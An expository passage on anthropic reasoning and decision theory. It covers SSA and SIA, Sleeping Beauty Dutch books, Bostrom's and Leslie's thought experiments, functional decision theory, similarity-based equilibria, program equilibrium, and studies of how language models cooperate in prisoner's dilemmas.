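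These four probabilities look unrelated, but the odds in favour of the large world show a pattern:

| | Before you choose | If you cooperate | If you defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SIA** | 50.5 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| **SSA** | 1 to 1 | 1.98 to 1 | 0.0198 to 1 |

In both rows, the odds are 100 times higher if you cooperate than if you defect. To see why, let *C* and *D* be the numbers of cooperators and defectors in a world. Under SIA, cooperating multiplies the prior odds by *C*(large)/*C*(small), and defecting multiplies them by *D*(large)/*D*(small). Under SSA, you also divide each number by the size of the reference class in its world. This changes the odds by the same amount whether you cooperate or defect, so it cancels when you compare the two. Under both assumptions, the factor is

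[*C*(large)/*D*(large)] ÷ [*C*(small)/*D*(small)]

which here is 100 ÷ 1. Adding bystanders to the reference class doesn't change it either, as long as the class still contains all the cooperators and defectors. SSA and SIA disagree about the starting odds, but they agree about how much the choice shifts them.

A choice is therefore evidence about size only if the ratio of cooperators to defectors varies with size. If the large world had 1,000 of each, the factor would be 1, and the large world would have a probability of 0.99 under SIA and 0.50 under SSA, whatever you chose. The ratio might vary because civilizations whose members cooperate survive longer and grow larger, or because ruthless ones spread further. Someone with no opinion about whether or how the ratio varies has no reason to treat her choice as evidence about size.

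This condition also shows that the ground is not fully separate from sampling. If the ratio varies between worlds, you don't know the cooperation rate, and your choice is evidence about both that rate and the population size. In the two-world example, the dependence *d* is 0.28 under SSA and 0.23 under SIA, both above the donation game's threshold of 0.13.

When the population size is uncertain, however, *d* alone does not settle the decision. Suppose that everyone in your world plays the donation game together, so that each cooperator gives $2 to each other player. Your payoff then depends on how many others cooperate, not just what share of them do. Under SSA, you should expect about 667 other cooperators if you cooperate and 29 if you defect. Under SIA, the numbers are 989 and 505. In each case, the difference is worth far more than the $5 you give up.

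Suppose the large world is reversed, so that it has 10 cooperators and 1,000 defectors. Under SSA, *d* is still 0.28, but cooperating is a mistake. If you cooperate, there are 9 other cooperators in either world and you receive $18. If you defect, there are 10 other cooperators and you receive $25. Your cooperation is evidence that a larger share of people cooperate, but only because it is evidence that there are fewer defectors.

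The starting odds matter most when the large world is enormous. If it has a trillion cooperators and 10 billion defectors, the factor is still 100. Under SSA, the probability that you are in the large world is still 0.66 if you cooperate and 0.02 if you defect, so cooperating raises the expected number of other cooperators by about 645 billion. Under SIA, you are almost certain to be in the large world whatever you do, so the expected number rises by only about 990. As the large world's population grows, the evidential gain grows in proportion under SSA but levels off under SIA.

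### When the act decides how many people follow

In the two-world example, your choice is a sample from a population whose size doesn't depend on you. Bostrom examines cases in which an act helps determine how many people will ever live. He assumes SSA with the universal reference class.

Adam and Eve are the only two people alive, and they know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy. If Eve conceives, they will be the first two of billions of people, an extraordinary position for a random observer. If she doesn't, they are the only people who will ever live, and their position is unremarkable. So even if the ordinary chance of pregnancy is one half, the chance given their position is less than one in a billion.

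In a second story, Adam wants to avoid hunting. He and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The ordinary chance of such a deer is one in 10,000. If no deer comes, two billion people will follow, and the probability that Adam is one of the first two is one in a billion, compared with 1 if a deer comes. It follows from Bayes's theorem that a deer is almost certain to come. A third story appears to involve backward causation. Adam has already shuffled a pack of cards, and the couple resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top.

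These results depend on SSA. Under SIA, a world with more people starts with proportionally more weight, which exactly offsets the lower chance of being one of the first two people in it. Adam knows who he is, so only one person in each possible world could be him, and the probability that the deer appears stays at one in 10,000.

Bostrom argues that Adam's resolution indicates that a deer will come but doesn't influence deer, so SSA doesn't give Adam magical powers. Adam is rational to expect a deer, but he would almost certainly be disappointed. An outside observer who knew the same facts, but was not one of the first two people, would still put the chance at one in 10,000. We can also say that if Adam had made the resolution, no deer would have come, because deer behave normally in the possible world most like ours in its laws and history. Adam can't draw this conclusion himself because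 he doesn't know that we will exist. If he knew that, he would be certain that the plan had failed.

Adam's situation is a myth, but Bostrom also describes one that people might be able to bring about. In 2100 an all-powerful and stable world government, UN++, learns of a series of possible gamma-ray bursts that would damage human settlements. Each has a 90 percent chance of happening. UN++ resolves that for every burst that occurs, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by *m*. For a single burst, the probability that it happens, given the resolution, is

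(0.9/*m*) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/*m*) = 9/(*m* + 9)

If *m* is 1,000, this is less than 1 percent. With ten possible bursts, the probability that none happens is about 91 percent.

Whether UN++ should adopt the plan depends on its decision theory. According to Bostrom, non-causal theories recommend the plan if the bursts are bad enough, because adopting it is evidence that they won't happen. CDT rejects the plan if a run of missing bursts would be mere coincidence. If such a run would count as a kind of causation, CDT has the odd result that UN++ should do whatever it initially guesses it will do, because it has reason to think it has this causal power only if it expects to adopt the plan.

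The philosopher John Leslie replied to Bostrom that SSA can't be applied in this way if the future is still open, and that the reasoning works smoothly only where the relevant events are as good as determined. Bostrom disagrees, and adds that one can stipulate a deterministic world and ask whether Eve's conclusion is any more believable there. The astronomer Milan Ćirković questioned whether anyone could be sure enough of the preconditions, such as that UN++ will never abandon its plan and that no aliens exist elsewhere. Bostrom grants that realistic doubts would make the shifts in probability smaller, but he thinks this only makes the strangeness harder to see.

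Another objection is that SSA conflicts with known physical chances. Bostrom imagines Joe, the only observer so far, who builds a quantum device with a one-in-ten chance of producing a zero. Any other digit will trigger a machine that makes 10,000 clones of him. Under SSA, Joe should be more than 99.9 percent confident of a zero. Philosophers usually hold that if you know the chance of an event, your confidence should match it, unless you have other information that bears on the outcome. Bostrom argues that Joe has such information because he knows he is the first observer. His belief is therefore consistent with the principle, but Bostrom still finds it deeply counterintuitive.

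These cases do little to connect agents who are permanently out of reach of each other. UN++ could not use the same trick on a distant government, by resolving to create vast numbers of people unless that government cooperates, because it would never find out what the government did and so would not know whether to carry out the threat. For agents with no causal contact, the evidence has to come from a link between population size and the ratio of cooperators to defectors, as in the two-world example.

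### Counting the population twice

Combining EDT with SIA leads to a further problem, because the number of agents then affects both the probabilities and the payoffs. The standard illustration is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her once, on Monday. On tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each waking feels the same to her.

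At each waking, the researchers offer Beauty a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $*X* on heads. She wants to maximize her total winnings. As of Sunday, a policy of always accepting has an equal chance of winning $2 or losing $*X*, so it is worth adopting if *X* is below 2.

When Beauty wakes, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2 if her reference class consists of her wakings, and SIA gives it 1/3. If she is an evidential reasoner, she knows that on tails she will make the same choice at both wakings, so she counts $2 for tails. Under SSA, accepting has an expected value of 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $*X*, and she accepts if *X* is below 2. Under SIA, it is 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $*X*, and she accepts if *X* is below 4. A causal reasoner counts only the $1 at stake in the present waking, which halves each limit:

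| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | Accept if *X* is below 2 | Accept if *X* is below 4 |
| **CDT** | Accept if *X* is below 1 | Accept if *X* is below 2 |

EDT plus SSA and CDT plus SIA both lead to the same bets as the best policy chosen in advance. An evidential reasoner who uses SIA counts the second waking twice, because she judges tails twice as likely as heads and also doubles the winnings. If *X* is 3, she accepts a bet that loses her an average of 50 cents per experiment.

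In *Putting a Value on Beauty*, Briggs (2010) turns this into a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a person accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking, she can take a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. With EDT and SIA, she values the waking bet at 2/3 × $10 − 1/3 × $20 = $0, so a few added cents are enough to persuade her. Apart from the few cents added to each bet, she loses $5 whether the coin lands heads ($15 − $20) or tails (−$15 + $10).

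Causal reasoners who give heads a probability of 1/2 have the opposite problem. In a Dutch book by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, which Briggs discusses, Beauty loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails in the Sunday bet. In each waking bet, she wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. She again loses $5 in either case. In Hitchcock's version, the bookmaker sleeps and wakes on the same schedule as Beauty, because if he came only on Mondays, she could infer the day from his visit. Briggs concludes that evidential reasoners should answer 1/2 and causal reasoners 1/3, and proves that both then avoid Dutch books under some natural assumptions.

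Armstrong instead concludes from the same pattern that nobody can infer Beauty's probabilities from her bets alone, since an evidential reasoner with SSA generally acts like a causal reasoner with SIA. His *anthropic decision theory* does without such probabilities and uses the ordinary chance of the coin, the fact that the copies decide alike, and what they value. If Beauty cares about total winnings, she accepts the bet when *X* is below 2. If the researchers create one or two copies of her rather than waking her twice, and she cares about the copies' average winnings, tails is worth $1 and the limit falls to 1. On this view, the dispute between 1/2 and 1/3 is partly about how much copies care about each other.

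*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) has Beauty maximize the growth rate of her wealth instead of her expected payoff. Her strategy is then consistent between Sunday and her wakings, and no Dutch book works against her.

### How far the match with the best policy extends

The agreement between CDT with SIA and the best advance policy extends beyond this bet. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that whenever all the dependence comes from exact copies, the best policy is one that a causal reasoner with SIA can accept. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine whether this also holds for weaker dependence. They suggest that a player in Newcomb's problem might be a simulation that the predictor is running. Finney (2002) had suggested something similar in a mailing-list discussion of SSA. If a player assigns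 a probability of one half to being the simulation, her choice has a one in two chance of causing the predictor to fill the box with $1,000,000, and even CDT favours taking one box, by $499,500.

A less accurate predictor raises the Sleeping Beauty question again. Suppose that half the time the predictor simulates the player once, and half the time she fills the box at random, so her predictions are 75 percent accurate. Simulation adds a second copy of the player, so under SIA the player assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation. Cooper and colleagues show that such models can reproduce many kinds of dependence, and that in those cases the best policy is always among those that CDT permits. But if the dependence changes abruptly with the player's policy, in some cases no reasonable set of beliefs about one's location makes CDT agree with the best policy.

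Even where the result holds, CDT may permit other policies too. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who tends to choose as she does but is more indecisive. The best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. CDT with SIA permits this, but it also permits always defecting and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, the worst policy available. It permits all three because CDT tests only whether changing one decision would help while the rest of the policy stays the same.

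EDT with SSA also matches the best policy only under certain conditions. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, and her reference class still includes Tuesday's waking, her probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. She will then take a single bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails, with a few cents added. If she also took a bet on Sunday that loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails, she loses about $5 whichever way the coin lands. Briggs recommends a rule to evidential reasoners that avoids this loss by keeping heads at 1/2 even after Beauty learns the day, which is called *double halving*. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues study a general form of this rule combined with EDT in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023).

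Double halving amounts to using SSA with the smallest possible reference class, which contains only agents with exactly the same information. In the two-world example, once you know that you have cooperated, this class contains only cooperators. Both worlds contain cooperators, so the large world keeps its probability of 1/2, and the same is true if you defect. The version of SSA that protects Beauty from these losses therefore implies that your choice gives no evidence about population size, unless it rules out a world where nobody makes that choice.

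Even the smallest reference class doesn't always protect evidential reasoners from a sure loss. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2017) constructs such a loss whether they assign heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. The construction relies on choices being evidence about each other across situations that are symmetrical but not identical.

This can happen in a simple case with coloured rooms. On heads, the researchers wake Beauty once, in a room that is white or black at random. On tails, they wake her twice, once in each colour. She wakes in a white room. This was certain to happen on tails but had a probability of 1/2 on heads, so tails has a probability of 2/3 even with the smallest reference class. If her choice in the white room is evidence that she chooses the same way in the black one, she also counts $2 for tails and accepts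 the original bet up to *X* = 4. The best policy is still to accept only up to *X* = 2, because the colours don't affect the payoffs.

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, thinks evidential reasoners can keep SIA, or SSA with a wide class, despite this. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will see that the two bets together guarantee a loss and commit to refusing the second. If she can't, she has to decide on waking using what she then believes, and she has no reason to ignore those beliefs just because her Sunday self would have wanted something else. He also finds it odd that a person's opinion about a coin should depend on her decision theory, or on whether she cares about other people's winnings. And since Conitzer's case also gives a Dutch book against reasoners who use the smallest class, avoiding Dutch books can't justify using that class.

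This is a good defence of SIA as a rule for forming beliefs, but a less convincing defence of the bets, because Beauty still loses money on average if she accepts at *X* = 3, and she can work this out when she wakes. An evidential reasoner can keep the beliefs and avoid the losses by being updateless and following the policy that looked best on Sunday. As DiGiovanni notes, her actions are then the same whether her beliefs follow SSA or SIA.

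### Adlam's objection to self-locating probabilities

SSA and SIA both assume that there is a right way to divide your confidence among the people you might be. *Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) argues that there is no right way in the purest cases, where you know everything about the world except which of several subjectively identical people you are. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, you can base your probabilities on the bodily processes that determined when you woke. But if someone makes a perfect duplicate of you, no process assigned you to one body or the other, so you have no comparable basis for your probabilities.

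Adlam objects to a common argument for equal probabilities, which is that a group wins the most money if everyone in it bets accordingly. She replies that this assumes a goal nobody has to share. She imagines five copies of a person who receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and food in proportion, so that they wake up with very different masses. Each then bets on which number she received. If the copies want the largest total winnings, they should all bet on 1. If they care about each copy in proportion to her mass, they should all bet on 10. Their goal determines their betting probabilities, and no experiment could show that those probabilities are wrong. Adlam concludes that such probabilities express a *caring measure*, which describes how much one values the winnings of each possible self.

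In the two-world example, the factor of 100 depends on treating yourself as equally likely to be any of the 1,010 people in the large world. If the players are subjectively identical until they choose, then on Adlam's view you could just as well assign a 50% probability to being one of the 10 defectors, given that you are in the large world. Under SSA, your choice would then be no evidence about population size. The objection is weaker if something you can observe, such as your upbringing, distinguishes you from the others, because whether people with that upbringing tend to cooperate in large worlds is an empirical question.

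Adlam's objection doesn't affect the advance policy for Beauty's bet, because that policy is calculated only from the chance of the coin and the value of the winnings. In this respect her view is close to Armstrong's. But someone who accepts her objection can't use SSA or SIA to show that a person unfamiliar with the debate is wrong about the size of the universe.

### Infinite populations

Several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite, in which case the calculations in this section need repair. Under SIA, any world with infinitely many people who could be you outweighs every finite world, and two such worlds can't be compared, because infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. SSA has a problem even within a single world. Briggs reports an argument by the philosopher Brian Weatherson that nobody can spread probability evenly over an endless list of duplicates.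 The probabilities must add up to 1, but the total is zero if each duplicate has a probability of zero, and infinite if each has the same positive probability. Weatherson suggests that a person in this position might have no precise probabilities about who she is.

The ratio of cooperators to defectors also becomes ambiguous. Suppose an infinite world repeats a pattern of 1,000 cooperators followed by 10 defectors. Counted in that order, there are 100 cooperators for every defector. But one can also list the same people by alternating one cooperator with one defector forever, which leaves no one out and gives a ratio of 1 to 1. The factor that measures how strongly a choice favours one world therefore depends on the order in which people are listed.

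The number of agents also affects the stakes. In the version of Newcomb's problem with cures, if infinitely many agents each save one life, they save as many lives in total as if they each saved ten. MacAskill and colleagues therefore treat the infinite case as a separate problem for their wager.

A natural repair is to count people within a sphere, let the sphere grow, and see whether the ratio converges. If one infinite world has 1,000 cooperators and 10 defectors per million galaxies, and another has 10 of each, the two-world calculation works as before, with density in place of population size. The repair works only if the result is the same wherever the sphere is centred. It also assumes that equal volumes of space should have equal weight, which doesn't follow from either SSA or SIA.

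## Similar source code: from identical programs to partial overlap

Two computers in different galaxies run the same deterministic program on the same input, and the program ends by printing either "cooperate" or "defect". If neither machine makes an error, both print the same word. Suppose you are one of these programs and haven't finished running. The other prints "cooperate" with probability 1 given that you do and with probability 0 given that you don't, so *d* is 1. Unlike the sampling argument, this argument doesn't require judging how much the members of a class have in common.

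It requires the same code, the same input, no randomness and working hardware. If the code is identical but one of the other conditions fails, *d* can take almost any value.

### Inputs, random numbers and hardware

Two copies rarely receive the same input, so identical code gives a high *d* only if the program responds in the same way to the inputs its copies receive. In the donation game, each player's letter might carry a different number from 1 to 20. If the program ignores the number, *d* is still 1. But suppose the program cooperates either on even numbers only or on odd numbers only, and you don't know which. You can then infer every other copy's choice from your own. Of the 19 others, the nine that share your parity choose as you do (a dependence of 1), and the other ten choose the opposite (a dependence of −1). The average is −1/19, so you should defect.

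Suppose the program cooperates with probability *q* and each machine draws its own random numbers. If you know *q*, your draw gives you no evidence about the other machine's draw, so *d* is 0 even though the code is identical. If you don't know *q*, the exchangeable model applies, and a uniform prior gives a *d* of 1/3. If both machines use the same pseudorandom generator with the same starting value, their draws are identical and *d* is 1 again.

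Two runs of the same large language model have identical code but independent randomness, because the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and the software then draws one. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often two such runs give the same answer. They gave 16 models open-ended prompts, such as to name a city or a colour, and repeated each prompt 50 times per model. On average, two runs of a model agreed 58 percent of the time when nothing depended on whether they matched, 72 percent when the instructions rewarded matching answers, and 27 percent when they rewarded different ones. For pairs of people, the figures were 14, 31 and 4 percent. Two runs of one model, Gemma3-27B, agreed 93 percent of the time even when the instructions rewarded different answers. Telling a model that its partner was an identical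 copy had little effect on the outcome.

These agreement rates are not values of *d*. A program that cooperates 90 percent of the time agrees with an independent run of itself 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). One run may be very good evidence about the next for someone who has never seen the program answer, but it is no evidence for someone who already knows the 90 percent figure.

Running the same program on different hardware matters only if the hardware makes errors. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, note that two calculators of different design both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 as long as they work. Suppose each machine independently prints the wrong word with probability *ε*, and you initially think the program is equally likely to print either word. Then *d* is (1 − 2*ε*)², which is 0.96 for an error rate of 1 percent. If all 19 other players in the donation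 game are copies of you, you should still cooperate at error rates up to about 32 percent.

### Leslie's double

The argument doesn't depend on computers. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie (1991) imagines crossing a plain and reaching what looks like a gigantic mirror, but when he pushes against it he feels flesh. The universe is symmetric and deterministic, so he is touching a double who does whatever he does. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, a second bird dies on the other side.

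Leslie accepts that he doesn't cause the second bird's death, because the double throws the second stone. But he can still ensure it, because the double would throw if he did. To have a bird killed where the double is, he only needs to kill one here. He calls this relation *quasi-causation*. It works in both directions, since the double equally ensures what Leslie does. Leslie also insists that the relation is more than evidence. He can be confident that the double will throw, but it is also a fact that the double would throw if Leslie did.

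Leslie then extends the idea to imperfect replicas. One computer simulates him but gets 8 percent of his choices wrong because of voltage irregularities. Another gets 8 percent wrong because its model of him is crude. Leslie sees no significant difference between the two when he has to choose, but that is true only if the crude model's errors are equally likely after either choice. Suppose he defects 92 percent of the time and the crude model always predicts that he will defect. It is right 92 percent of the time, but its prediction is the same whatever he does, so *d* is 0. If voltage errors reverse 8 percent of the simulated choices, whichever they are, *d* is 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84. A replica's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to *d* unless one also knows how often it errs after each choice.

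### Logical dependence and common causes

The dependence between copies of a program doesn't require a shared history, though most copies have one because someone copied the program. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine finding two working calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and one by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. Each calculator's answer is still evidence about the other's, so the dependence needn't be an ordinary correlation due to a common cause, like the one between smoking and cancer if a single gene caused both.

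The two kinds of dependence also differ in what you must know before they disappear. Once you know whether a person carries the gene, her smoking is no further evidence about cancer. With two copies of a program, you can know their whole history, code and input and still learn the second output from the first. If both machines are computing the billionth digit of π, you can have the code in front of you without knowing the digit, then see it on one screen and know what is on the other. The dependence disappears only when you work out the answer yourself. Because the fact you are missing is a logical one, writers call this *logical dependence*.

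Leslie's quasi-causation is broader than this, since it requires only that two things behave alike because their natures are similar. He applies it to two squash balls that bounce alike and to a man and a frog who both withdraw a limb from a pin. He excludes coincidences, as when one person swallows twenty aspirins to cure himself and another does so to kill himself. He also excludes the shared causes themselves. If the same genes make identical twins smoke and fall ill, one twin's smoking may quasi-cause the other's smoking but not the other's illness.

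### How the decision theories treat a copy

Yudkowsky and Soares make logical dependence the basis of *functional decision theory* (FDT). An agent who follows FDT regards her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. When she imagines a different output, she also changes everything that depends on it, including the choices of other agents who compute the same function, and keeps the rest of the world fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of dependence *subjunctive dependence*. It includes ordinary causal dependence, as when a clerk writes down what a calculator in Paris displays, but not coincidences. If that calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

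In a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, an FDT agent cooperates because she concludes that her twin is reasoning the same way and will reach the same conclusion. In the smoking example, she smokes because no copy of her reasoning determines whether she gets the disease.

FDT lacks a clear account of what it means to imagine a different output. If the function returns "defect" for a given input, it does so in every possible world, so supposing that it returns "cooperate" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so one could derive that the twin would also have cooperated or that she would still have defected. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They regard the problem as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably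 about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. This defence is reasonable when two agents plainly compute the same function, but it helps less when they are only partly alike, because FDT assumes that one already knows what depends on one's output.

An evidential reasoner avoids impossible suppositions because, before she decides, she gives some probability to each output. She needs only the probability of the twin's act given each of her own, and the shared code matters only because it gives her a reason to think those two probabilities differ. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a formal theory with a similar structure. Its agents include themselves in their model of the world, so what an agent learns about its own policy also informs its predictions about similar agents. An evidential reasoner must remain uncertain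 about her own choice, however, because probabilities conditional on an act she is sure not to perform are undefined.

An evidential reasoner also has to count every source of dependence. Suppose the average *d* in the donation game is 0.20, with 0.10 coming from players who run her computation and 0.10 from a mood that all the players happen to share. She compares 0.20 with the threshold of 0.13 and cooperates. An FDT agent counts only the 0.10 from shared computation, so it defects.

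A causal reasoner replies that a copy's act is not an effect of hers, however reliably the two match. Leslie quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a prisoner should betray his partner no matter how alike they are or how sure they are of deciding alike, since the partner will betray him or not "regardless of whether he ratted". Leslie objects that this treats two linked choices as if they were separate. If an actor imitated your every move with only occasional mistakes, you would not reason that betrayal is better whatever he does. A causal reasoner can agree about the actor, because in that case your act causes his.

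CDT and FDT differ on what to suppose when you imagine acting differently. Under CDT, you suppose that your act changes and your copy's stays the same. If you are both deterministic programs with the same code and input, this can happen only if one of the machines malfunctions. Under FDT, you suppose that both machines work and both outputs change, which is impossible if the function actually returns something else. A player who trusts her hardware has reason to find CDT's supposition irrelevant to her choice. But a causal reasoner can reply that any supposition about what would have happened requires some small departure from the facts, and that a malfunction in one machine is at least possible.

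### A mixture model for partial overlap

Distant agents are very unlikely to be exact copies of anyone on Earth. The simplest way to represent partial overlap is a *mixture model*. With probability *s*, the other agent runs the same relevant computation as you and does what you do. Otherwise its choice is independent of yours, and it cooperates with some probability *r*. The probability that it cooperates is then

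- *s* + (1 − *s*)*r* if you cooperate
- (1 − *s*)*r* if you defect

The difference, *d*, equals *s* whatever *r* is. In the donation game, an evidential reasoner cooperates if *s* exceeds about 0.13. If *s* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.5, she expects $22.80 from cooperating and $20.20 from defecting. When cooperating sacrifices very little compared with its benefits, a tiny overlap is enough. Leslie describes a prisoner who can gain a million minutes of freedom through mutual cooperation, or one extra minute by betraying a partner who cooperates. A correlation of one in a million then suffices, and he thinks it would be "science fiction" to say that no such correlation could exist. But a low threshold is not evidence that the actual correlation exceeds it.

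The model assumes that your choice gives no evidence about whether the other agent runs your computation. This assumption can fail if cooperators and defectors reason in different ways. Suppose most defectors follow the familiar argument that defecting pays more whatever the others do, while cooperators follow a rarer argument. Another player shares your computation with probability 0.60 if you defect, but only 0.05 if you cooperate. With *r* at 0.1, another player cooperates with probability 0.145 if you cooperate and 0.04 if you defect. The dependence is the difference between these, 0.105, which is too low for cooperation even though a defector shares a computation with most of the other players.

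*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of games on nearly the same idea. Everyone starts with the same strategy, and one player considers switching to another. She assumes that each other player will make the same switch with probability *b*. If no player then expects to gain by switching, the common strategy is a *b-similarity equilibrium*. When *b* is 0, this is an ordinary *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing her strategy alone. When *b* is 1, it is whichever strategy is best if everyone follows it. In the donation game, each player gets $38 when everyone cooperates and expects $5 + $38(1 − *b*) from defecting, so cooperation is stable if *b* is at least about 0.13, the same threshold as before. For *b* between 0 and 1, some games have no such equilibrium.

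Kundu and colleagues also tested whether language models follow such a rule. They told nine models that another agent's decision-making was a certain percentage "similar" to their own and had them play a prisoner's dilemma in which the threshold for *b* is 1/2. Six models always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 percent when the score was 80 percent, and it never cooperated at higher scores. When the researchers raised the benefits of cooperation so that the threshold fell to 20 or 10 percent, three of the models they retested switched to cooperation at much lower scores. This suggests these models' choices depended on the payoffs and not just the word "similar".

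The mixture model's weak point is its assumption that *s* is meaningful, as a further test shows. When the researchers told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly defected at scores below 100 percent but sometimes cooperated at 100 percent.

Scores from real tests raised a different problem, because they depended on the test. The same models had high agreement on moral dilemmas and personality questions but low agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. When they played each other, they mostly cooperated if they used the moral score and almost always defected if they used the exam score. Two agents can therefore have several values of *s*, and the mixture model does not specify which one to use.

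Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, do not rely on a given score. They report that agents built on large pretrained models consistently settle on cooperation when they plan optimally in simple social dilemmas. In their explanation, an agent infers whether its partner behaves as it does, then treats its own deliberation as evidence about the partner. Kundu and colleagues note that these agents make the inference from a history of interactions, which agents who never meet do not have.

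### Agents who see only how different they are

An agent might not know another agent's code but still have a reliable measure of how much that code differs from its own. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study this case in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023). Two people, the *principals*, each write a policy to play a game for them. A function called *diff* compares the policies and gives each a number, possibly with random noise, that indicates how different they are. A policy is a rule that turns this number into an action or into probabilities of actions. It receives no other information about the other policy.

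In one of their examples, each player of a prisoner's dilemma either cooperates, which gives the other player $3, or defects, which gives herself $1. A policy consists of a single threshold. It receives a number equal to the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus noise spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold. If both principals choose a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate.

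Suppose one principal tries to exploit the other by lowering her threshold from 1 to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so her policy defects whenever the noise exceeds 0.8, which is 20 percent of the time. The other policy also responds to the gap, defecting whenever the noise exceeds 0.9, which is 10 percent of the time. On average, she gains 20 cents from her own defections and loses 30 cents from the other policy's. Neither principal can do better by changing her threshold alone, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both to set a threshold of 1. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, for example when both thresholds are 0 or lower.

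The main theorem is that, in any game of this kind, a combination of strategies can occur in equilibrium under some *diff* function exactly when each player gets at least her *minimax payoff*, the lowest payoff the other player can hold her to. The proof uses policies that follow the agreed strategy when the *diff* function returns 0 and punish when it returns 1. The function returns 0 only if the other policy is exactly the one prescribed. A single bit of information can therefore support every outcome that players could support by reading each other's complete code.

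The theorem is so general partly because the *diff* function doesn't have to measure ordinary similarity. For example, if cooperating gives the other player $2 instead of $3, in one possible outcome one player always cooperates while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. The *diff* function that supports this outcome assigns a difference of 0 to two different policies but 1 to a policy and its exact copy. A second theorem excludes such results in symmetric games where each player's act adds a fixed amount to each payoff. It shows that if *diff* treats the players alike, is lowest for copies and provides little information when it is high, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff.

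Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks can learn such policies. They used a more complex prisoner's dilemma in which each network had to produce a whole function, and how cooperative that function was depended on how close it came to a target. Each player received −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. The networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they ended near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26.

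The researchers then added a first stage in which each network learned to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage but became less cooperative while training against each other. Of the 28 runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. Networks can therefore learn similarity-based cooperation, but in these experiments they needed the first stage to do so.

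None of these results requires evidential reasoning. A principal's choice of policy affects the number the other policy sees, and that number affects what the other policy does, so a causal reasoner has reason to write a policy that cooperates with similar ones. Agents in distant galaxies have nobody to compare them and report the result, so similarity can support cooperation between them only if one agent's choice is evidence about the other's.

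### Programs that read each other's code

Similarity is not necessary for cooperation if programs can read each other. In the theory of *program equilibrium*, each principal submits a program that receives the other's code as input before it plays. The earliest cooperative solution to the prisoner's dilemma in this setting did rely on similarity, using a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both principals submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. But the rule is fragile, because an extra space in one of the programs makes both defect.

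Later programs, such as those of LaVictoire and colleagues, instead cooperate if they can prove that the other will. Two such programs can cooperate even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic: if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If it is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and so will cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and the programs find that proof and cooperate.

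This proof assumes programs that can search without limit, but in 2019 the mathematician Andrew Critch published a version for programs with bounded resources. Such programs need hardly any code in common to cooperate. Conversely, two copies of a program that always defects never cooperate, even though their code is identical.

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that complete access to another agent's code is rare in practice, and that it usually creates many equilibria, some of which leave one or more players far worse off than they would be in equilibrium if the programs could not read each other. For agents who can never exchange a signal, lack of access is the greater obstacle, because a program can't prove anything about code it has never seen unless it can first work out from general knowledge what that code is likely to be.

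## Attempts to define how similar two programs are

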